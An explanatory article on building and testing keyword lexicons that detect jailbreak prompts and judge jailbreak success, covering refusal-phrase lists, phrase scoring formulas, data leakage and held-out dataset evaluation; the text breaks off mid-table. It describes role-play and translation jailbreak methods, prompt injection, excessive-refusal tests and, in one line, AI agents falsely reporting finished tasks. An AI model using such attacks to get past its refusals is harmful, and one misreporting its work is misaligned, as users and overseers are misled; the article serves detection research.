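# Do keyword detectors learned from data carry over to new attacks and new models, and how can held-out slices test it?

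## What is a data-driven keyword detector, and what is it used for?

A data-driven keyword detector is a list of words and phrases, called a lexicon, that a program learns from labelled examples and then looks for in new text. The entries may carry weights, so that one phrase counts for more than another. Researchers who study the safety of language models use these detectors to flag prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, and to judge from the model's answer whether the attempt worked.

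Such an attempt is called a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a chatbot to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookshop tells its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. The chatbot refuses when a customer asks for the ending directly, but names the murderer when the customer asks it to play a librarian writing a full plot summary for the catalogue. The chatbot is the target model, and role-play is the attack method, the procedure for getting past the refusal. Asking in another language would be a different method, and methods that work in the same way form an attack family. A judge, which can be a person or a program, then reads the answer and decides whether it reveals the ending. If the customer tries role-play on 20 novels and the judge finds the ending in 5 of the answers, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%.

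PandaGuard, a testing framework built by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), uses the same roles and adds a defender, which filters or alters text going into or out of the model. Its benchmark covers 19 attack methods and 49 models. Nobody reads every answer at that scale, so the judge is usually a second language model with grading instructions, a trained classifier, or a fixed rule such as a keyword list. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports that almost every jailbreak paper takes its ASR from an automated judge, and that researchers rarely check the judge. The choice of judge matters a good deal, since on 596 answers with human labels, three language-model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

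### Reading the answer or reading the prompt

A response-side detector reads what the target model wrote. A prompt-side detector reads what the user wrote. "Positive" means something different for each.

| | Response-side detector | Prompt-side detector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | An answer in which the attack succeeded | A prompt that is an attack |
| False positive | A failed attack counted as a success | A harmless prompt flagged as an attack |
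| False negative | A successful attack counted as a failure | An attack that passes unflagged |
| Usual job | Computing the ASR | Blocking or logging inputs |

In the bookshop example, the chatbot might play along with the librarian scene for a page and never mention the murderer. If a response-side detector counts this as a success, that is a false positive, and it makes the reported ASR too high. A prompt-side detector produces a false positive if it flags a teacher's request for a librarian character in a reading lesson, which burdens an honest user.

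The positives a detector should flag can be all attempted attacks or only those that produce harmful output, and the two sets differ because many attacks fail. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of detection as attacks change from month to month, reports results for each. One of its methods, which does not use a word list, flagged 1% of harmless inputs, 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, and 81.5% of all attempts. The first figure is a false positive rate, the share of real negatives that a detector flags by mistake. The other two are true positive rates, the share of real positives that it flags.

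A false positive rate also depends on which harmless text goes into the test. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses 80 harmless prompts, 50 of which are deliberately awkward questions about security, chemistry, medicine and history. Its prompt-side detector is not a keyword detector either, but such prompts are hard for a word list to classify because harmless and harmful questions on these subjects share many words. For reference, the same experiments include two response-side keyword rules, one matching refusal phrases and the other matching phrases that signal compliance. Both scored 0.0 on a small model that had no safety training and produced no standard refusals. The paper rightly attributes this to a mismatch of protocol, since a rule about the wording of answers has little to match when the model never learned that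 wording.

### The hand-written refusal list

The best-known keyword detector in this field is a hand-written list of refusal phrases, not one learned from data. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains none of the listed phrases. Later papers credit the list to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced an automated attack known as GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and released their code. Their stated criterion was broader than any list. They counted an attack as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the harmful behaviour, and accepted that telling this from a refusal might take human judgment.

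*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the list with 18 entries, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "I am not allowed to". The rule can wrongly count a response as either a success or a failure. The librarian scene with no murderer in it counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, while "I'm sorry to spoil it, but it was the gardener" counts as a failure because it contains "I'm sorry".

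Researchers know about these errors and still use the list, often alongside a second judge. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a keyword-based ASR next to verdicts from other judges and examines where they disagree. The English-only list missed some refusals written in another language, and it matched some harmful answers because they ended with a warning that the activity was illegal. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also uses string matching as a baseline and finds that it agrees poorly with human judgments. Park and colleagues compared the list with human labels, chose GPT-4 as the judge for their main results, and kept the list for two further datasets. Others have dropped the list. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures ASR with a language model instructed to count an answer as a jailbreak if it gives usable help, even if it includes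 a warning or a partial refusal.

Few papers use the list unchanged. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) kept most of the original strings and added refusals seen during evaluation, for a total of 28, including "Hello!". *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list because it tested more models. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) removed some low-probability words and added phrases from its own experiments. *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) removed "As an", "As an AI" and "As an Assistant" because, under one defence, those words often appeared in helpful answers to harmless questions.

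Some edits are odder. The list in *KDA* (2025), adapted from another group's, treats "awesome coffee", "creativity" and "positivity" as signs of refusal. These are presumably traces of how some model once changed the subject, but they are ordinary words anywhere else. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, left explicit refusals out of its list so that the remaining phrases would pick up safety warnings inside harmful answers.

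The edits make ASRs hard to compare across papers. Zhao and colleagues deleted "As an" from their list in 2024, but it is still on the list Park and colleagues printed in 2026. An answer that begins "As an experienced librarian" and then names the murderer is a failed attack under Park and colleagues' list, but a successful one under Zhao and colleagues' list if nothing else in it matches.

### What changes when the phrases come from data

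*Gradient Cuff* (2024) points out that it is difficult to write down every phrase that might matter. In the patching described above, authors respond to this by looking at some answers, noticing what the list got wrong, and adjusting it. A data-driven detector makes this process systematic. An algorithm starts from labeled examples, such as answers marked "attack succeeded" or "attack failed", and selects the phrases that best separate the two groups. The lexicon can then include signs of success as well as signs of refusal, but mistakes in the labels also carry over into it.

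A data-driven keyword detector needs more than phrase counts. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) collected safe answers from three model families to 2,000 harmful prompts and ranked the most common openings. Mistral's most common opening was "It's important to note that", which occurred 192 times. This shows how Mistral declines, but an answer that complies could open with the same words. Only a comparison with answers from successful attacks would show whether the phrase belongs in the detector's lexicon, or how much weight it should have.

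A weighted lexicon gives each text a score instead of the yes or no that the hand-written rule gives, and the user picks the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more real positives but also raises more false alarms. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

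### Why anyone still uses keywords

Keyword detectors are used mostly because they cost nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses a keyword judge, described as "deterministic, free, and instantaneous", as its primary measure of attack success rates across 82 models. The judge counts an answer as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least ten characters long. It was applied to about 215,000 answers. The paper checks the success rates with GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, but on only 493 of the 2,622 prompts because of the expense.

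The two judges ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, although the keyword judge was the more permissive and the absolute rates differed. That is decent support for using a cheap list to order models. It says less about ordering attack methods, since all the prompts came from one benchmark. (Readers who go to the paper should know that Helm and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrongly detected refusal, the reverse of the usage in the table above.)

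The second advantage of keyword detectors is that the same list always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Language-model judges can return different verdicts on identical inputs, a problem that Shen and colleagues cite from earlier studies. Keyword verdicts are also easy to explain, because anyone can look up which phrase matched. Zhao and colleagues could trace their false alarms to three list entries and delete them, a repair that isn't possible with a neural classifier.

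Keyword lists are also used to build defences. Zhao and colleagues used keyword matching to find which harmful prompts Llama 2 and Vicuna refused, 302 for one and 140 for the other, and drew on refused prompts of this kind to develop their defence. Helm and colleagues used their keyword judge to pick out sample refusals, which they placed in front of user prompts as a defence. A mistake in the list can therefore affect a defence as well as the reported results.

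### The transfer problem

Park and colleagues describe the usual ASR as a function of the target model and the attack. A lexicon also depends on both, because its phrases come from answers that certain models gave under certain attack methods, or from the prompts of those methods. Its users then apply it to other models and attacks.

A response-side lexicon learned from role-play attacks may treat stage directions and character names as signs of a successful attack. If the next attack works by translation, the answers will be in Spanish and contain none of those phrases. A prompt-side lexicon has the same weakness, since words like "pretend" and "character" are good evidence of a role-play attack but no evidence of a translated one.

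Models' refusal wording differs by developer and by generation. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, 72% of the 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no explanation were identical. Llama-3.1-8B's stock refusal was "I can't fulfill that request." Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Counts in *From Threat to Tool* show that Llama tends to open with "I can't" and Qwen with "I'm sorry", so a lexicon fitted to Qwen's apologies would miss many of Llama's refusals.

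This can also happen to a hand-written list. The 18 phrases in Park and colleagues' printed list include "I cannot" but not "I can't". Applied literally, they match nothing in the stock refusal of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models scored with the list, so that refusal would count as a successful jailbreak. The 28 strings in *AutoDAN* miss the same refusal because they include "I can't provide" and "I can't assist" but nothing that covers "fulfill".

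Learning the phrases from data would probably fix that case, provided the training data included Llama. But a detector's performance on models and attacks outside its training data has to be measured, because high scores on familiar material are a poor guide to it. Park and colleagues give an example from a different kind of detector, a classifier that uses the target model's internal activations to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. Its AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.890 when the system prompts used for testing came from a different collection than those used for training. They suggest that prompts within a collection tend to share a template, and that the classifier may have relied partly on the template.

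## How is the word list learned from labelled examples?

To build a response-side lexicon, a researcher runs attacks on one or more target models, saves the answers, and labels each one as a successful or failed attack. A program then splits the answers into short phrases, counts how many answers of each kind contain each phrase, and keeps the phrases whose counts differ most. The same procedure can build a prompt-side lexicon from attack prompts and harmless prompts. Almost every step involves a choice that can change the list.

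### Collecting and labelling the texts

The labels depend on the definition of success, which varies between studies. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sorted ChatGPT's answers by hand into eight types, then merged most of these into compliance and refusal. They counted an answer as a refusal if ChatGPT disavowed it but then gave it anyway. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which labels a small Llama model's answers to 11,000 prompts, treats a disclaimer as a form of compliance. A phrase like "I do not condone this" could therefore become a sign of refusal in one word list and compliance in another. Counting disclaimers as compliance makes more sense for judging jailbreaks, because a harmful answer is still harmful when it comes with a warning.

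Hand-labelling is slow, so some researchers label examples with rules instead. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) used heuristic judges to label the answers for a word-based detector tested across four models. A lexicon trained on labels like these will partly reproduce the rules behind them.

A provider's filter can stop a request before the model answers it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these cases from refusals that the model writes. On one test of excessive refusal, the filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. If the filter returns a standard notice, a program trained on both notices and answers will learn the provider's wording along with the model's.

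Another problem is that when a model repeats a stock refusal, as GPT-4o often did, a simple count treats every copy as new evidence.

### Cutting the text into phrases

Before counting anything, the program converts the text to lower case and makes the punctuation uniform. Inconsistent apostrophes can cause it to miss matches. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched 360 answers from three small models for refusals, using a hand-written pattern that included "I can't". They found 91, but would have found only 71 without converting curly apostrophes to straight ones, because Llama had typed the other 20 with a curly apostrophe. Their study was about bias, but a jailbreak lexicon would miss the same answers without that conversion. NFKC normalisation, a common clean-up step that replaces many variant characters with standard ones, doesn't change the curly apostrophe,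 so the program has to convert it separately.

The program next splits the text into words. Many researchers use scikit-learn, a free Python library, for this step, but its default settings are poorly suited to refusals. According to scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* guide, the default splitter keeps only words of at least two characters and breaks contractions at the apostrophe. "I cannot" becomes "cannot", which does little harm. "Step 1" becomes "step", and "I can't" becomes "can", which is nearly the opposite of what the model wrote.

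Kashif and colleagues had a similar problem with HurtLex, a published dictionary of offensive language. It flagged every refusal they gave it, because their program split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex lists "can". Without that entry, it flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the refusals.

By default the library also counts only single words, so the user has to ask for phrases of one to three words. Longer phrases are more specific, but they spread the examples over more entries. *From Threat to Tool* lists the ten most common five-token openings of Llama's refusals, including "I can't accommodate that request" (249 answers), "I can't fulfill that request" (246) and "I can't support that request" (180). All ten begin with "I can't", and together they account for 1,119 answers. That two-word phrase covers them all with one entry, but it would also match "I can't recommend this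 enough". With phrases of one to three words, the program can count and compare the short form and some of its longer versions.

Many text-processing programs also delete very common words, known as stop words. This is a mistake when detecting refusals, which often depend on stop words such as "I", "not" and "can". Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, kept stop words and punctuation for a prompt-side detector because the wording of an attack can also depend on them.

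Finally, the program drops phrases that occur in too few texts, and the minimum is typically two. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which detects AI agents wrongly reporting that they finished a task, uses that minimum and keeps up to 30,000 terms.

### Scoring the phrases

Suppose a researcher has 200 answers to a single role-play attack, 100 from successful attempts and 100 from failed ones. "I cannot" occurs in 5 successes and 80 failures, "step 1" in 60 and 2, and "as the character" in 40 and 1. For any phrase, let *a* be the number of successes that contain it and *b* the number of failures that contain it, and let *c* and *d* be the numbers of successes and failures that do not. The smoothed log-odds score is

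$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{a+0.5}{c+0.5}-\ln\frac{b+0.5}{d+0.5}$$

For "step 1" this is ln(60.5/40.5) − ln(2.5/98.5), or about 4.1. A positive score means the phrase is more common in successes, a negative score means it is more common in failures, and zero means it is equally common in both. Without the added 0.5, a phrase that never occurs in one of the groups would get an infinite score.

The formula counts the number of answers that contain a word, not the word's total occurrences. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses the same kind of count to find words that ChatGPT favours, because the aim is to measure how widely a word is used rather than how often. This suits refusals too, since an answer that repeats "I cannot" four times is still one refusal.

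The weakness of log-odds is that it overrates rare phrases. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, showed this with speeches on abortion in the US Senate. When they ranked words by smoothed log-odds to see what separated Democrats from Republicans, obscure ones such as "bankruptcy" crowded out words with an obvious bearing on the debate. A minimum count only partly helps, because the top of the list then fills up with words that barely pass the minimum. Their remedy was to divide each score by its standard error, which gives a z-score:

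$$z = \frac{\text{log-odds}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a+0.5}+\frac{1}{b+0.5}+\frac{1}{c+0.5}+\frac{1}{d+0.5}}}$$

A rare phrase has at least one very small count, so its standard error is large and its z-score shrinks. With this change, the Senate lists showed Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women and their right to choose.

Chi-square is an older alternative. It measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the phrase had nothing to do with the label. With *N* for the total number of answers,

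$$\chi^2=\frac{N(ad-bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

Stanford NLP's *Chi2 Feature selection*, a textbook page, gives 10.83 as the chi-squared value that a word unrelated to the label would exceed only once in a thousand tests. If a program tests 10,000 unrelated phrases, about ten should pass by chance.

The table shows all three scores for the role-play example and two more invented phrases. One is common and somewhat more frequent in successes, and the other is rare and comes from a single story.

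| Phrase | Successes (of 100) | Failures (of 100) | Log-odds | z-score | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 5 | 80 | −4.2 | −8.4 | 115 |
| "step 1" | 60 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 79 |
| "as the character" | 40 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 47 |
| "you can" | 60 | 30 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 18 |
| "the old lighthouse" | 8 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 8 |

The scores rank the last two rows differently. Log-odds puts "the old lighthouse" well above "you can", while the z-score and chi-square put it well below. The choice of formula matters much less for phrases that are neither very rare nor very common. Chi-square also has no sign, so "I cannot" ranks first even though it marks failure, and the program has to check the counts to tell whether each phrase indicates success or failure.

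The real problem in this table is "as the character", which none of the formulas identifies. It scores almost as high as "step 1" on log-odds and easily passes the chi-square cut-off, but it reflects the attack method rather than whether the attack succeeded. Successful answers contain it because the prompt asked the model to play a character, and failures lack it because a model that refuses usually drops the role. Such a phrase is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label only because of how the training data were assembled. The counts don't separate it from "step 1" because all 200 answers come from one attack method.

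Data from a second attack method would expose phrases that are specific to the first. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) compares the vocabulary of two groups of texts from AI agents. It computes z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower of its two scores. For jailbreaks, two attack methods could replace the two benchmarks. If "as the character" never appears in answers to a translation attack, its log-odds there is zero, and the phrase falls to the bottom of the list. But good phrases can fall too, such as a refusal formula that models only use when someone asks them to play a role.

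### Scoring all the phrases together

The scores so far treat each phrase separately, which leads to lists with redundant phrases. In a news example from Stanford NLP, the method picks "kong" although it has already picked "hong". A refusal lexicon built this way is likely to contain "cannot", "I cannot" and "I cannot assist". If the program adds up their weights, a single "I cannot assist" counts three times.

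Logistic regression avoids much of this by fitting all the weights at once. The input is usually a TF-IDF value for each phrase, which stands for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In scikit-learn's version, a phrase *t* that occurs tf(*t*) times in an answer, and in df(*t*) of the *n* training answers, gets the value

$$\text{tf-idf}(t)=\text{tf}(t)\times\left(\ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)}+1\right)$$

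The part in brackets is larger for rarer phrases. In the example it is 1.8 for "you can" and 4.1 for "the old lighthouse". It doesn't depend on the labels, so TF-IDF alone can't show which phrases indicate success. By default the library then scales each answer's values so that their squares add up to 1. This gives "I cannot" a higher value in a one-line refusal than in a two-page answer, so the detector becomes sensitive to length as well as wording.

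The regression gives each phrase *j* a weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and scores an answer by multiplying its TF-IDF values by the weights and adding them up. Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the values of answer *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* for its label, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The L1-penalised version chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w_0+w\cdot x_i)}\right)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

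The left-hand sum measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The right-hand sum is a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. The words with nonzero weights form the list, and a larger λ makes it shorter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* uses the more common L2 penalty, which squares the weights. This shrinks them but rarely makes any of them zero, so the model can have thousands of small weights, too many to read through.

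Rankings from this model can differ sharply from those in the table. When "cannot" and "I cannot" occur in nearly the same answers, one may get all the weight and the other none, and a slightly different sample could reverse them. The model also gives more weight to phrases that account for cases the other phrases miss. If the 40 successes with "as the character" are mostly ones without "step 1", then "as the character" gets a large weight. Fitting the phrases together therefore removes duplicates but not the shortcut.

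Monroe and colleagues argued against using classifiers for their own purpose. They already knew each senator's party and wanted to describe how the parties spoke, whereas a classifier predicts party from words. A jailbreak detector does need to predict the label from the words. That is a good reason to prefer logistic regression if only prediction matters, but the simpler scores are easier to check by hand.

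### Choosing the list size and the threshold

When terms are scored separately, the usual procedure is to keep the *k* highest-scoring terms and discard the rest, as Stanford NLP's textbook describes for text classification in general. There is no standard value for *k*. *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* compared five selection methods and found that removing up to 98% of the distinct terms in a collection of news stories made a classifier more accurate. In the Stanford textbook's comparison, chi-square selection worked best with about 300 terms.

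Those results are for sorting documents by topic. Refusals have a smaller vocabulary, and the hand-written lists in the previous section had between 18 and 30 entries. A learned list can easily grow too long for its data. Akinrele and Gowda allowed up to 20,000 one- and two-word terms but trained on only 694 prompts, so some terms will match the labels by luck.

The last step is to choose the threshold score for counting an answer as a success. If the three main phrases are weighted by their log-odds, an answer that contains both "step 1" and "as the character" scores 7.9. An answer in which the model stays in character but withholds what was asked for scores 3.8, and a successful answer in Spanish with none of the phrases scores 0. A threshold of 2 would count the evasive role-play as a success and miss the Spanish answer. Raising the threshold to 4 fixes the first error, and "step 1" alone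 is still just enough to pass.

Akinrele and Gowda worked on detecting ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions meant to override the ones it already has. They set their thresholds on a validation set, which is labelled data kept apart for such choices. They tried many thresholds, then froze the one with the best macro-F1, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms and gives the two classes equal weight.

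Even so, the threshold was the weak point of their word-based model. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, the model ranked prompts quite well (AUROC 0.90), but its accuracy at the chosen threshold was only 60%. Flagging every prompt would have scored 73%, because most of the test prompts were attacks. The low accuracy may be partly because the validation set had only 41 harmless prompts, which is very few for setting a threshold.

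### An early case from 2023

Reuter and Schulze carried out most of this procedure shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Their detector classified responses, but it recognised refusals in general rather than failed jailbreaks specifically. They collected 1,706 answers: 985 to questions from Quora, 700 to template sentences about American political figures, and 21 to prompts from a newspaper article about bias in ChatGPT. They labelled 1,060 answers as compliant and 646 as refusals, including 215 in which ChatGPT answered a more acceptable question instead.

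They trained two models on TF-IDF values for phrases of one to three words. Logistic regression classified 90.6% of answers correctly, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 86.7% correctly. BERT, a neural network that reads words in context, reached 96.5%. Labelling every answer compliant would have been correct 62% of the time. Both word-based models therefore achieved most of BERT's improvement over that baseline, though logistic regression made more than twice as many errors as BERT.

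The strongest signs of refusal were "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model". The researchers were surprised that "the" strongly indicated compliance, and suggested that it reflects the declarative style of ordinary answers. Someone writing a list by hand would be unlikely to include it. The pattern may also hold for other models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B does not refuse, 31.2% of its answers open with "The" and another 28.2% with "To".

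Reuter and Schulze then used their refusal classifier, a BERT-era equivalent of an inexpensive judge, to label answers to 10,000 more Quora questions. They trained further models to predict from the question alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. This is harder than classifying the answer, and the best model reached 75.9%. They left the political prompts out of this training data because those came from only eight templates, so words like "poem", "statue" and "murdering" would have carried too much weight. They spotted this problem, which is the same as the one with "as the character", because they had written the templates themselves.

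All the answers came from ChatGPT, and none of the prompts was built as a jailbreak. The accuracies show that one model's refusals are easy to learn, but they are not evidence about other models or about attacks.

### Newer ways of finding the phrases

More recent work has automated parts of the search, mostly for refusals. The simplest method is to count how refusals begin. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses this method to pick "I" as the marker for Llama-3.1-8B and either "I" or "As" for Qwen3-8B. These markers opened a large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. Scikit-learn's default tokenizer drops one-letter words, so it would have removed "I" before the count.

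Refusals don't always come at the start of an answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) instructs a language model to find the first place where an answer explicitly declines and to copy 4 to 12 consecutive words from there. If a sentence offers help with writing but declines to write fake reviews, the model should copy only the part that declines. Remarks that something is illegal or unethical don't count unless the answer also declines. The copied passages could serve as candidate phrases for scoring, with much less irrelevant text around them, but running a language model takes more compute than matching keywords, which are attractive partly because they need so little.

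Position matters because newer models mix refusal wording with help. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a hand-written list of refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while language-model judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the list gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because the model words its refusals conversationally. Learning from recent answers should help with both problems, since the program would give less weight to openings that often precede real help and might pick up some of the conversational wording. But conversational phrases also appear in ordinary answers, so they will probably be weaker evidence of refusal than "I cannot" was in 2023. Even Llama's stock refusals can mislead a list of short phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* notes that they sometimes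 end by asking whether there is "something else I can help you with", and "I can help" looks like compliance.

Phrases that signal success are harder to mine than phrases that signal refusal, because refusals resemble one another whatever the request was, while the wording of a successful answer depends mostly on its subject. Successful answers share either a format, such as numbered steps, or something the attack introduced.

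### Selection and thresholds are part of training

Choosing the phrases is part of training, just as fitting their weights is, so both should use only the training examples. An experiment in scikit-learn's *common pitfalls* guide shows why. It generates 200 examples with 10,000 random features each and assigns the labels at random, so the expected accuracy is about 50%. Picking the 25 best features using all 200 examples, then splitting the examples into training and test sets, gives a test accuracy of 76%. Splitting first and picking features from the training set alone gives 50%.

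A small jailbreak study has similar numbers, with 200 answers and several thousand candidate phrases. With so many phrases, a few will match the labels of the test answers by chance, and if the selection step includes those answers, it will pick those phrases. The list then contains information from the test set, even though the later fitting doesn't use that set.

Test data can leak into the detector through the threshold in the same way. A researcher who adjusts the threshold until the detector does well on a held-out attack has used that attack's labels to build the detector. The same applies to the minimum count, the list size and λ if the researcher picks them by looking at test results. Even the document frequencies in TF-IDF should come only from the training answers. Akinrele and Gowda followed this rule by keeping their outside data sets out of feature design, model fitting, model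 selection and threshold setting.

Editing a word list by hand in response to examples is also a form of learning from them. The previous section described researchers who extended their refusal lists with phrases they had seen during evaluation. This is sensible maintenance, but they can no longer use the same evaluation to test the new list. Similarly, someone who deletes "as the character" after seeing it fail on a translation attack has trained on that attack, and needs a different one to test whether the shorter list is better.

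## Why does an ordinary random split overstate transfer?

In a random split, a researcher shuffles all the labelled examples together, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this several times so that every example is tested once. Either way, the test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, where a source can be a published dataset, an attack method or a target model. The score is a fair estimate of how the detector will do on more examples from those sources, but often a poor one for other sources, because part of the score can come just from recognising the source.

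### How a source gives away the label

Suppose a prompt-side detector trains on a collection of role-play attacks and an archive of harmless office emails. In this data, every prompt containing the word "Subject" is harmless, though the word has nothing to do with whether a prompt is an attack. The test emails in a random split contain "Subject" too, so relying on the word raises the detector's test score. If the next attack arrives by email, the same word counts as evidence that the attack is harmless.

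"Subject" is a shortcut here, like "as the character" in the previous section. A format, a typical length, a language or a repeated template can also become a shortcut if it is more common in sources that are mostly attacks or mostly harmless.

How much a shortcut can earn depends on how mixed the sources are. Let source *s* supply a fraction *q<sub>s</sub>* of the examples, and let *p<sub>s</sub>* be the fraction of its examples that are attacks. A detector that knew only the source, and always guessed that source's more common label, would have an accuracy of

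$$\sum_s q_s\,\max(p_s,\,1-p_s)$$

This is 50% if every source is half attacks, and 100% if each source contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. Real benchmarks can be close to the second case. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the size and make-up of each dataset in a benchmark of 105,000 prompts, and applying the formula to those figures gives 90%. A detector could therefore reach 90% accuracy on that benchmark without having learned anything about attacks.

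Random splits also put near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts, most from a small stock of templates and documents, and trained a neural text classifier on them. On a random split it scored 100%, and 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then withheld three types of attack from training and used new documents and new wording in the test set. The same classifier scored 75.5%, compared with the 66% it would have scored by flagging every prompt.

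Near-copies don't explain all of that drop. When Akhi added just 24 examples of two withheld types to the training data, accuracy on a related subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%, so the earlier errors came mostly from a lack of exposure to those types. To control for copies, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a prompt on one side of the split, and *Gate AI* (2026) compares ordinary folds with folds that keep near-duplicates together. Neither step removes other similarities between prompts from the same source.

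Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested prompt-side detectors that were much closer to a lexicon, combining TF-IDF values with a few simple measurements such as length. They collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources. When they shuffled all the prompts together before splitting them, the best of these detectors came within one point of a far larger neural model on F1, a score that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. When they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, all of these detectors scored below 0.43. Since 97% of those test prompts were attacks, the detectors must have caught fewer than three in ten of the attacks.

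The detectors also classified 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence. A word that never occurred in training adds nothing to the score, so an attack in unfamiliar words scores like a text with no warning signs. But part of the drop may have occurred because the held-out sources include AdvBench, which consists of harmful requests stated directly, so the test changed what counted as an attack as well as where the prompts came from.

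### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, direct harmful requests and ordinary harmless text. Two of them used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them for the main test. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts and six contain both.

The detectors are linear probes. The researcher runs each prompt through a language model, records the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and uses logistic regression to classify the prompt from those activations. This is the same kind of regression as in the previous section, but its inputs are activations instead of TF-IDF values, so the detectors' scores are not direct evidence about lexicons.

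There is also some evidence that probes pick up much the same things as word counts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases. On familiar datasets the probes scored above 98%, and naive Bayes usually scored above 95%. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of the attack prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still called most of these harmless questions malicious. When the researchers reworded the questions to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The paper does not report how naive Bayes did on unseen datasets.

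To measure transfer, Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), which adapts an established method from other areas of machine learning. For each dataset *D<sub>i</sub>* in the collection 𝒟, a classifier *f* trains on all the other datasets and is then scored on *D<sub>i</sub>* alone:

$$\text{LODO}_i=\text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\,D_i\right)$$

A dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all the held-out datasets and computed one AUROC per model.

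| Model the probe reads | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out datasets AUROC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A fall from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outscores an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. For the smallest model, it rises from 0.2% to 17.1%. Some of this increase may come from the pooling, which mixes scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Those scores may not be on a common scale, and the best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

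Accuracies for single datasets are not affected by pooling. Six datasets have an official test split, so accuracy on familiar data can be compared with accuracy when the whole dataset is left out of training. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The two accuracies in each row come from somewhat different samples, so the gaps between them are approximate.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Official test split | Whole dataset held out | Gap in points |
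|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
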